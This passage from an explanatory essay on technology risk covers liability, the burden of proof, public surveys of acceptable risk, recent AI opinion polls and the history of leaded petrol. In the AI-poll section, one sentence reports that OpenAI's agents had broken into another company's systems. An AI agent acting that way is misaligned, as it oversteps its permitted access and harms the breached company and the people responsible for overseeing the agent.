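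The dilemma is a problem both for permissionless innovation, because a government may be unable to deal with problems as they appear, and for prior approval, because early tests may miss the most important effects. Collingridge wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps, keep them flexible and learn quickly while mistakes were still easy to correct. He did not conclude that governments should stop new technologies until somebody proves them safe. For the additive, small steps could mean selling it first in one region with closely monitored wells, though even a small trial could leave a permanent residue there.

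### When the company cannot pay

A maker of the additive would pay for the test and lose profits while waiting, but the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Liability is meant to correct this by making the maker pay for harm after it happens. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

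Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sees advantages in liability. A company often knows its product better than a regulator does, and courts have no work to do until someone is hurt. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more to run for each dollar a victim receives.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to take care when it could do more damage than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If such a plant had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $5 billion, the expected harm would be $5 million a year. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability would be $100,000 a year. A safety system that cost $1 million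 a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 million a year, but the company's expected liability by only $50,000. The company would have no financial reason to install it, and might build a plant that isn't worth its risk.

Insurance can help, because an insurer with enough money to pay claims has a reason to charge careless companies more. But a company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay for the harm itself has little reason to buy full cover. Even if the law requires full cover, the insurer can charge careless companies more only if it can check how careful they are. Shavell points out that it is easier to check whether a safety device is installed than how well a utility trains its operators.

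Liability also fails when harms can't be traced to their source, as with the skin cancers Brooks described. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, gives the example of a patient whose lung cancer might have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. Making the plant pay for every case nearby would be unfair and could close a useful business. If the plant escapes liability for three out of four of the cancers it causes, a court could in theory compensate by charging four times the damage each time the plant is found liable. That would restore the plant's incentive to be careful, but the damages would be more likely to exceed what it can pay.

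Congress responded to this problem in the nuclear industry with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies were reluctant to invest in nuclear power, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Act encouraged them by capping what a reactor's owner could owe the public after an accident. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor.

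The American cap on liability for one nuclear accident is about $16.3 billion, including a 5 per cent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. The largest American claims so far, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million. But damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has passed $90 billion. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

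Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because reactor owners avoid paying for the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a dependable source of money, and that owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. The supporters have a point, since a single company could go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion. But the owner whose reactor failed would pay the same share into the common fund as every careful owner. The prospect of losing the reactor is a strong incentive to prevent an accident, but the owner would owe little more if the accident were ten times worse. Neighbours cannot insure themselves against losses above the cap, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

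The United States therefore also requires reactors to have a licence before they operate. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies can escape lawsuits or run out of money. Liability can provide most of the protection against the food colouring, because hives are traceable, appear quickly and cost little compared with the maker's assets. The opposite is true of the fuel additive, so its maker should have to produce good test results before selling it.

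### Thirty-five releases

A regulator who judges products one at a time can approve a series of small risks that adds up to a large one. Suppose each release carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, independent of the others. The chance of getting through n releases safely is 0.98 to the power n. This first drops below half at the 35th release, when it is about 49.3 per cent and a catastrophe is more likely than not. After 100 releases, the probability of a catastrophe is about 87 per cent.

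A regulator who allows any product with a risk below 5 per cent would approve all of those releases. If the public wanted the total risk over 35 releases to stay below 1 per cent, each release could have a risk of at most about one in 3,500.

Kahn and his colleagues rejected a version of this argument. They accepted that anything with a constant chance of happening will happen eventually, but called the point insignificant because conditions never stay constant for long enough. That is a fair reply to somebody predicting disaster over thousands of years, but it is much less reassuring if a company makes 35 similar releases in a decade.

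They also gave a good reason to treat a total catastrophe differently from other harms. They compared killing everyone in the next generation with killing a tenth of a per cent of each of the next thousand generations. The number of deaths is the same, but humanity survives only in the second case. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also destroy all the benefits people would otherwise have enjoyed later, so even one release needs a very low threshold.

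The figure of 35 depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the whole technology has a hidden flaw, which would cause a catastrophe on the first release. If the first release goes well, the flaw doesn't exist and the other 34 are safe. Under this assumption, the total risk is 2 per cent, however many releases follow.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is harmless and a 50 per cent chance that each release carries a 4 per cent risk. The first release still has a 2 per cent risk, but the total risk over 35 releases is about 38 per cent instead of 51. If all 35 cause no harm, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 50 to about 19 per cent, and the risk of the next release falls to about 0.8 per cent.

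A record of safe releases can lower the estimated risk of the next one, but only if the next one is similar. Thirty-five safe trials of a weak pesticide are little evidence that one a hundred times stronger is safe. The risk per release can also rise if each product is more powerful than the last, or fall if engineers learn to build better safeguards.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. It also can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology.

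Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Governments there could ban the research, but students would work out the secret, and a few people would use it to destroy cities.

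Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He argues that governments currently cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or work together to solve serious global problems, and that some people would cause enormous destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

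Inventions affect one another, though the urn makes it easy to assume that each draw is independent. A new vaccine can make a dangerous virus less threatening, so drawing a white ball may turn a black one grey. People also have some choice over which technologies they develop first. Bostrom acknowledges that a period of vulnerability can end when someone invents an affordable defence.

A burden of proof on the innovator would offer little protection against a bomb anyone could make. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard knows that his discovery is dangerous, but keeping it secret doesn't help because other physicists will soon make the same discovery. For inventions this easy to misuse, Bostrom thinks protection could require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that stronger global government could create a single point of failure, so that one bad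 decision would affect every country at once.

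## What behaviour, surveys and experiments show about accepted risk

To decide how safe a technology must be, a regulator needs to know how much danger people will put up with and what they want in return. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested inferring this from accident statistics. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science*, he assumed that a society finds by trial and error a tolerable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If he was right, a regulator can learn what a country's people accept from the death rates they have lived with for years, without having to ask them.

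### Starr's accident statistics

Starr measured risk as the chance of dying per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars. For voluntary activities such as hunting, skiing and smoking, he measured benefit by what the average participant spent on them. For involuntary ones, such as living in a country that runs on electricity, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's yearly income. He then plotted risk against benefit.

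Starr found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the danger from something twice as valuable. He thought that people might judge other risks against the death rate from disease, which is about one in a million per hour. More Americans travelled by car as driving grew safer, and by the time most did, the risk had settled slightly below that of disease. Starr thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement of what risk was acceptable.

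Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce these results from Starr's own data because the neatness of his mathematics had made them suspicious. They were working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis.

Part of Starr's evidence for a cubic relationship came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their pay. But miners earn most of their wage for digging coal, and would earn that part even in a perfectly safe mine. Otway and Cohen put this basic wage at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. When they subtracted it, the cubic relationship disappeared, and risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay for danger. Large coal mines also generally paid better than small ones and had fewer accidents, the opposite of what extra pay for danger would produce. Connolly and Mazur added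 more kinds of mine and more American states, and saw no grounds for inferring any relationship between pay and accidents.

The comparison between voluntary and involuntary activities was just as fragile. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's points, risk rose as benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk for a voluntary activity but 64 times the risk for an involuntary one. The two curves also cross, so no single number can describe the gap between them.

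Starr had only four points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so Otway and Cohen left them out. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got about $100. They didn't claim their figure was better, or that anyone should rely on their curves, because moving a single point could change the result. Counting motor vehicles as involuntary is also debatable. Harvey Brooks would have agreed with Starr, but a reader who thinks people choose to drive would have two points left.

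While car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. People may have started driving because they could afford to, rather than because the roads had become safe enough for them.

Otway and Cohen still thought that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk. They objected to the formulas, which other writers had begun to treat almost as laws of behaviour despite Starr's own warnings.

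### Putting up with a risk

Even perfect accident statistics would record only how many people died. Otway and Cohen pointed out that such statistics can't show how dangerous people believed an activity was at the time, or what they hoped to gain from it. For example, a man who took up smoking in 1935 accepted the risk he had heard of, which was much smaller than the actual risk.

The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg raised a different objection in a newspaper column in January 1970. He could make household electricity safer by paying for good wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family to be careful. Spending on such precautions is a fair measure of how much people value safety. But he could buy no such protection from a nuclear accident, and wrote that he was "not sure where I could emigrate". He wanted the law to move the burden of risk for untried technologies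 from "a helpless consumer public" to the people who sponsored and profited from them, as it already did for food additives.

Starr protested that he had only described the balance society struck between risks and benefits, not recommended it. He also noted that household wiring is equally dangerous whichever kind of power station supplies it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Lederberg's point about choice. Starr accepted that this point was relevant to his own distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks.

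If Lederberg is right, Starr's two groups of statistics reflect the preferences of different people. Skiers decide for themselves how much danger to accept, whereas a power station's death rate mainly shows how much danger engineers, owners and regulators were willing to impose on the people living nearby. Public anger may have pushed that rate down, but the statistics can't show how much further the neighbours wanted it to fall.

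### Asking people directly

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues instead surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. One group rated the benefits to society and another the risk of death, giving the lowest item a 10 and rating the others relative to it.

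Everyone then judged whether each item "could be riskier", was "presently acceptable" or was "too risky". Those who answered "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". The instructions defined an acceptable risk as a level at which more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity, rather than as an ideal level. Without that explanation, people could have asked for no risk at all.

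The participants judged half of the risks too high, 40 per cent acceptable and 10 per cent lower than they needed to be. Starr had inferred from the survival of these activities that society accepted their dangers, but the participants, a small part of that society, mostly disagreed. Starr was partly right about benefits. The participants saw little connection between how useful things were and how dangerous they currently were, but they would accept somewhat more risk from the useful ones. The correlations were modest, at 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

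The League's members were liberal and environmentally minded, so a more typical group might have complained less. The members also did not have to give up anything for the safety they asked for. For example, a woman could say that cars should be several times safer without having to drive at 20 miles an hour herself.

The participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new, controllable or deadly it was. Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors. One is dread, which is highest for disasters that kill many people at once and that people fear instinctively. The other is unfamiliarity, which is highest for new risks with delayed effects that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well.

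*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up that used the same 30 items, added students, members of the Active Club, and experts on risk. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to deaths, and depended heavily on dread and on how likely an accident was to be fatal. The League's members and the students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky.

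Much of the gap came from what people imagined would happen in a bad year. When asked to suppose that the next year would be disastrous, nearly 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. That figure excluded later cancer deaths, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. But the lay participants were probably wrong about the numbers, and a regulator who followed their answers exactly would spend too much on reactors and too little on surgery or X-rays.

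This doesn't make dread irrational, because expected deaths leave out other things people can reasonably care about. Someone can know that two hazards kill the same number of people a year and still think it worse to lose a whole town at once, or to face a danger she cannot control.

### The survey repeated in 2013

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online with the same 30 items. They recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept the 75 who had evidently read the instructions. Each person received $3 for about an hour and a half of work.

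People still ranked the items in much the same order as in 1978, with correlations of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Dread and unfamiliarity again accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales, though dread now had a larger share. Nuclear power, which had been an outlier on both factors, fell to tenth place for unfamiliarity but remained high on dread.

| Judgement of current risk | 1978 | 2013 |
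|---|---|---|
| Too risky | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 8% |

The fall in complaints could mean that the public had come to accept these technologies, but some of them had also become safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that deaths from aviation accidents had fallen steadily since the 1970s even as passenger numbers grew, and that the share of Americans who smoked had dropped from 34 to 19 per cent. Their participants were also more varied than the League's members. Both surveys had too few people to determine how much each of these changes contributed.

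In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they thought greatest, and allowed more risk where they saw more benefit, but neither pattern was statistically significant in 2013. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average judged that risk about acceptable. Those who had rated risks wanted skiing to be twelve times safer, but thought pesticides could be somewhat riskier. It is hard to believe that Americans want this from their government. The questions may be too difficult to answer 30 times in a row, and the survey gives better evidence of which risks worry people than of exactly how safe they want each technology to be.

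Once Fox-Glassman and Weber took dread into account, people rated better-known dangers as riskier than unfamiliar ones, contrary to a common assumption. Handguns, smoking and police work frightened people more than food colouring did, although people thought they understood food colouring less.

### Polls about AI

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, systems that would outperform people at practically everything. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

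This question comes close to asking who should bear the burden of proof, and the answers went heavily against developers. But the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough evidence and people who would refuse it regardless of the evidence. The word "proven" also leaves the standard of proof undefined, as it does in David Brower's slogan. The institute had a stake in the result too, because it was publicly calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

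Pollsters without that stake have also found a cautious public. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, and 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. It found that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 81 per cent put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A large majority also wanted companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development.

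Two other surveys from the same summer help show how much the results depend on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults from a randomly selected panel in late winter and again in June and July. Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* describes a HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters in July.

| Subject | One way of asking | Another way of asking |
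|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down | Would it be good or bad? 55% good, 13% bad (Reuters/Ipsos) | Slow or stop it to understand the safety risks better? Nearly 80% in favour (Quinnipiac) |
| Competing with other countries | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead? 23% staying ahead (Reuters/Ipsos) | Is it important to stay ahead of China? 69% yes (Quinnipiac) |
| A data centre nearby | 49% opposed, 21% in support, the rest neither (Annenberg) | 72% opposed (Quinnipiac) |
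| AI in general | Favourable or unfavourable? 56% favourable (HarrisX) | More harm or more good in daily life? 53% more harm (Quinnipiac) |

Questions about competition with China show most clearly how framing affects poll results. Most people want the United States to stay ahead of China, and most would put safety first if they had to choose. A politician could quote either result honestly and leave voters with opposite impressions. Quinnipiac's question about slowing down also included a good reason to do so, and it combined slowing with stopping. Reuters and Ipsos gave no such reason, and about a third of their respondents were unsure or did not answer.

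The samples and dates also differ, so wording may not explain all of each gap. Pollsters can isolate its effect by giving different versions of a question to matching groups, as the American pollster Donald Rugg did in 1941. In one group, 62 per cent said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, while in the other only 46 per cent said it should forbid them, though both answers mean a ban. A law that does "not allow" a technology until it passes a test may therefore attract more support than one that "forbids" it until then.

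Recent news can't explain all of the unease in the September polls. The polls followed months of alarming headlines. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But in March, before these events, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. September's 53 per cent was about the same, allowing for the margin of error.

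Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the public was using AI more even as its opinion of AI got worse. In the March poll of 1,397 adults, 27 per cent said they had never used AI tools, down from 33 per cent a year earlier, according to TechSpot.

The polls suggest that acceptance has not grown with use, contrary to what Starr's method would imply. An office worker can use a chatbot every day and vote for a slowdown without being confused or hypocritical. If she gave it up, she would lose its help and do nothing to prevent the harms she fears, because everyone else would keep using theirs.

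Majorities on specific questions can also hide how many people are undecided. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent a positive one, so half gave neither answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research, but majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Claims Journal quotes Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, as saying that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

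### Why people keep what they have

Status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has, can help explain why people tolerate things they say they dislike. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In their experiments, people imagined choosing among investments, and more of them chose an investment when the question described it as the one they already held.

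*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, reports the same result for a technology people already lived with. It surveyed Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group that already had a reliable supply, 60 per cent preferred to keep it, and only about 6 per cent wanted the frequent power cuts that the other group had, even for a bill 30 per cent lower. In the group with frequent power cuts, 58 per cent preferred to keep their existing service, and only about 6 per cent would pay 30 per cent more for the reliable supply. Differences in income or need may explain some of this, but probably not such a symmetrical result. If the utility had looked only at what each group accepted, it would have concluded that both had the service they wanted.

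Defaults can also conceal what people would agree to. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online about donating their organs. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to be donors. Of those who were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent remained donors. Of those who had no default and had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. The people who had to opt in were therefore probably more willing than their inaction suggested. People who do nothing about a new technology may likewise be willing or unwilling to accept it, and nobody can tell which without making them choose.

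### Omission bias

Omission bias, another well-known finding, seems to point the other way. People mind a mistake of commission more than a worse mistake of omission, as Herman Kahn suspected. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron demonstrated this in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They told participants that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives, but many participants refused the vaccine unless it killed far fewer. On average, this group would tolerate about five deaths per 10,000.

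Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the original questionnaire had confused people, and found much less bias when they asked more clearly. The general tendency has held up better than the vaccination example. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined the results of earlier studies and found that people on average judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, though the size of the effect varied widely.

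Societies have mostly presumed new technologies safe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people especially dislike harm from actions. Selling an untested fuel additive is an action, so the deaths it causes should seem worse than deaths from sticking with the old fuel.

The most likely explanation is that the bias works differently on the person who has to decide. Where a product needs no approval, a regulator acts by banning it. A mistaken ban injures an identifiable company and its customers, whereas a regulator who leaves a harmful product on sale has only failed to intervene, and the maker gets most of the blame. Where a product needs prior approval, the regulator acts by licensing it, which fits Kahn's complaint that officials are too reluctant to approve drugs. But the same bias would make officials too lenient where products can be sold without approval.

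This would explain why both rules tend to persist once a country adopts them. But the explanation is an inference from what volunteers say about imaginary cases, and regulators also have to consider budgets, lobbyists and courts.

The public is usually not asked to decide whether to accept a new technology. Once the technology is part of daily life, anyone who proposes restricting it has to defend the change. For example, a council that wants to remove cars from streets where children once played has to justify this to drivers.

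### Objecting to the test

Under a presumption of safety, companies can sell a product to everyone without first comparing it with the alternatives. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, found that many people prefer this to a proper test. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects including health care, the design of self-driving cars and aid to the poor.

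In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections when doctors insert a tube into a vein. Some participants read that he has the safety steps printed on doctors' badges, and others that he puts them on a poster in the treatment rooms. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other for a year, then adopts the more effective one for all patients. Participants generally rated the badges and the poster as appropriate, but they rated the experiment considerably lower, even though every patient in it would receive one of the two methods that other participants had approved of. Participants with more education or scientific knowledge were no less likely to object, and relevant professionals objected too.

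Meyer and colleagues think people overlook that a director who gives everyone the badges is also trying something whose results he doesn't know, and that he will learn less from it than from a trial. This is close to Martin and Schinzinger's argument that all engineering is an experiment on the public. If an untested launch seems like an ordinary decision and a careful trial seems like experimenting on people, a company that wants to avoid criticism has a reason to skip the trial.

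Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn doubted that people dislike experiments as such. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people rated a company's experiment about as acceptable as the worst policy in it. They also showed why comparing average ratings can mislead. Suppose half the participants rate the badges 5 and the poster 1, while the other half do the reverse. Each method averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the method they like less, the experiment averages 1. It then looks as though people object to testing two methods they accept, when each person actually objects to one of the methods.

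Asking each person about all three options can settle this. Patrick Heck, Christopher Chabris, Duncan Watts and Meyer did so in 2020, in five studies with 1,955 participants. Many people still rated the experiment below both methods it compared, so Mislavsky and colleagues' explanation can't account for the whole effect.

Researchers dispute how common the aversion is. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis argued in 2023 that it does not appear to generalise. Randi Vogt and colleagues, including Meyer, asked clinicians and lay people about medical trials, including trials of Covid-19 treatments. They reported in 2024 that between 28 and 57 per cent, depending on the scenario, objected to a trial, rating it below both of the treatments in it, while between 6 and 35 per cent rated it above both.

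All of these studies use brief descriptions of imaginary decisions. In the experiments they describe, nobody asks the patients for consent, and a respondent might think to object to that only when she reads the word "experiment". Her worry would be reasonable, but it applies equally to the director who puts up the poster without asking anyone.

### Accepted, or never asked

A company that cites decades of use without complaint has some evidence that people accepted the risk if they knew about it and could easily have avoided it, but few technological risks meet both conditions. In the California survey, people said even frequent power cuts were their first choice, so a lack of complaints about a danger nobody can see is very weak evidence that anyone agreed to it.

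But the public might have accepted these technologies if asked. Participants in 2013 judged two-thirds of the risks acceptable, and even the League's members in 1978 mostly wanted things made safer and gave little sign of wanting to get rid of them. People who object to a technology often seem to want it made less dangerous, which they can't express by voting for or against it.

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI, and most want companies to go more slowly and to show that their systems are safe. But a respondent who wants AI slowed down may also expect it to help find a cure for her illness, and neither of the September questions about slowing down asked how long she would be willing to wait. A town that votes against a reactor or a waste store, by contrast, gives up the jobs it would have brought.

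## Case histories: warnings missed and false alarms

Only hindsight can show whether a warning was right. The imaginary fuel additive whose residue stays in soil and water for decades resembles tetraethyl lead, which oil companies sold in petrol for most of the twentieth century.

### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 1926

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which let car makers build more powerful ones. Needleman and Gee point out in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves. The dispute was over whether the small amount in exhaust fumes would hurt anyone.

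The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale in February 1923. According to the historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them replied that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the petrol would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk, Midgley answered that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that there were no experimental data.

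GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes. At first the bureau was fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had the right to comment on manuscripts, and soon afterwards the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, got the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a newspaper saw them.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Thomas Midgley, who had developed the additive, blamed careless workers. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its tests had found no danger to the public. The New York Times later reported more than 300 cases at a DuPont plant that the workers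 called "the House of the Butterflies", because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects.

On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought industry, unions and public health experts together in Washington. He told them that no federal law would let his service control the additive's shipment between states, even if they found it harmful. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He had written privately that nobody should introduce such a substance until it was "proved harmless".

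Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom GM had hired the year before, took the opposite position. He said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but that they should not discard something so useful "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this rule put the burden of proof on the critics while the industry controlled most of the information they needed to meet it.

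Like Kehoe, the president of the American Public Health Association saw no grounds for a ban, citing city health statistics, and most of the public health experts wanted further study. Ethyl suspended sales that month, and the conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven scientists. The committee was supposed to answer by 1 January if possible (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*).

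The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, as long as regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use. But it warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease that its study could not detect, and it urged Congress to pay for more research. The government never did this research. Kehoe carried on the studies at Ethyl's expense, and sales resumed in 1926.

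A different burden of proof would have mattered most at this point, when the petrol was already off the market and the evidence about long-term harm was inconclusive. Sales could resume because the critics had to prove harm. If Ethyl had been required to prove safety, it would have had to wait for longer studies, or at least accept independent monitoring as a condition of selling.

Requiring proof of safety before leaded gasoline first went on sale in 1923 would have protected the public only if someone independent had also chosen the tests. The committee studied only adult men, and Ethyl could have passed a similar test without anyone examining a child. Waiting would have had drawbacks, but it would not have meant giving up cars, because GM's own researchers had found that alcohol also prevents knocking.

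### Patterson's measurements and the phase-out

For the next forty years, Kehoe dominated lead research. The industry built his laboratory and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year, which came from the University of Cincinnati. He taught that some lead in the body was natural, and that young children did not suffer lead poisoning when their blood contained less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams.

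Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had learned how widespread lead contamination was while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. He estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would have without industry, and that city air contained about 2,000 times as much. Kehoe's comparisons could not reveal this because any healthy control he might have used had also absorbed lead.

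Patterson argued that obvious lead poisoning was the extreme end of a range of effects, and that doctors might be unable to detect the milder ones, though his figures did not show that any particular person was ill. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with the lead industry to decide whether lead was dangerous. Nriagu reports that by the early 1970s American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

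Leaded gasoline fell out of use partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were adopting to control pollution. Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered reductions on health grounds, because it feared that someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The industry sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court held, five to four, that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling meant that, half a century after the conference, critics no longer had to meet Kehoe's standard of proof.

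Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of American leaded gasoline sales to 1986, although small amounts remained legal until 1996. Most of Europe stopped selling it around 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. Other researchers linked levels far below Kehoe's threshold to lower IQ in children. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 each on average. They had to estimate exposure before 1976 from petrol use, so the total is rough, but even a figure several times smaller would be very large.

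### The cyclamate ban

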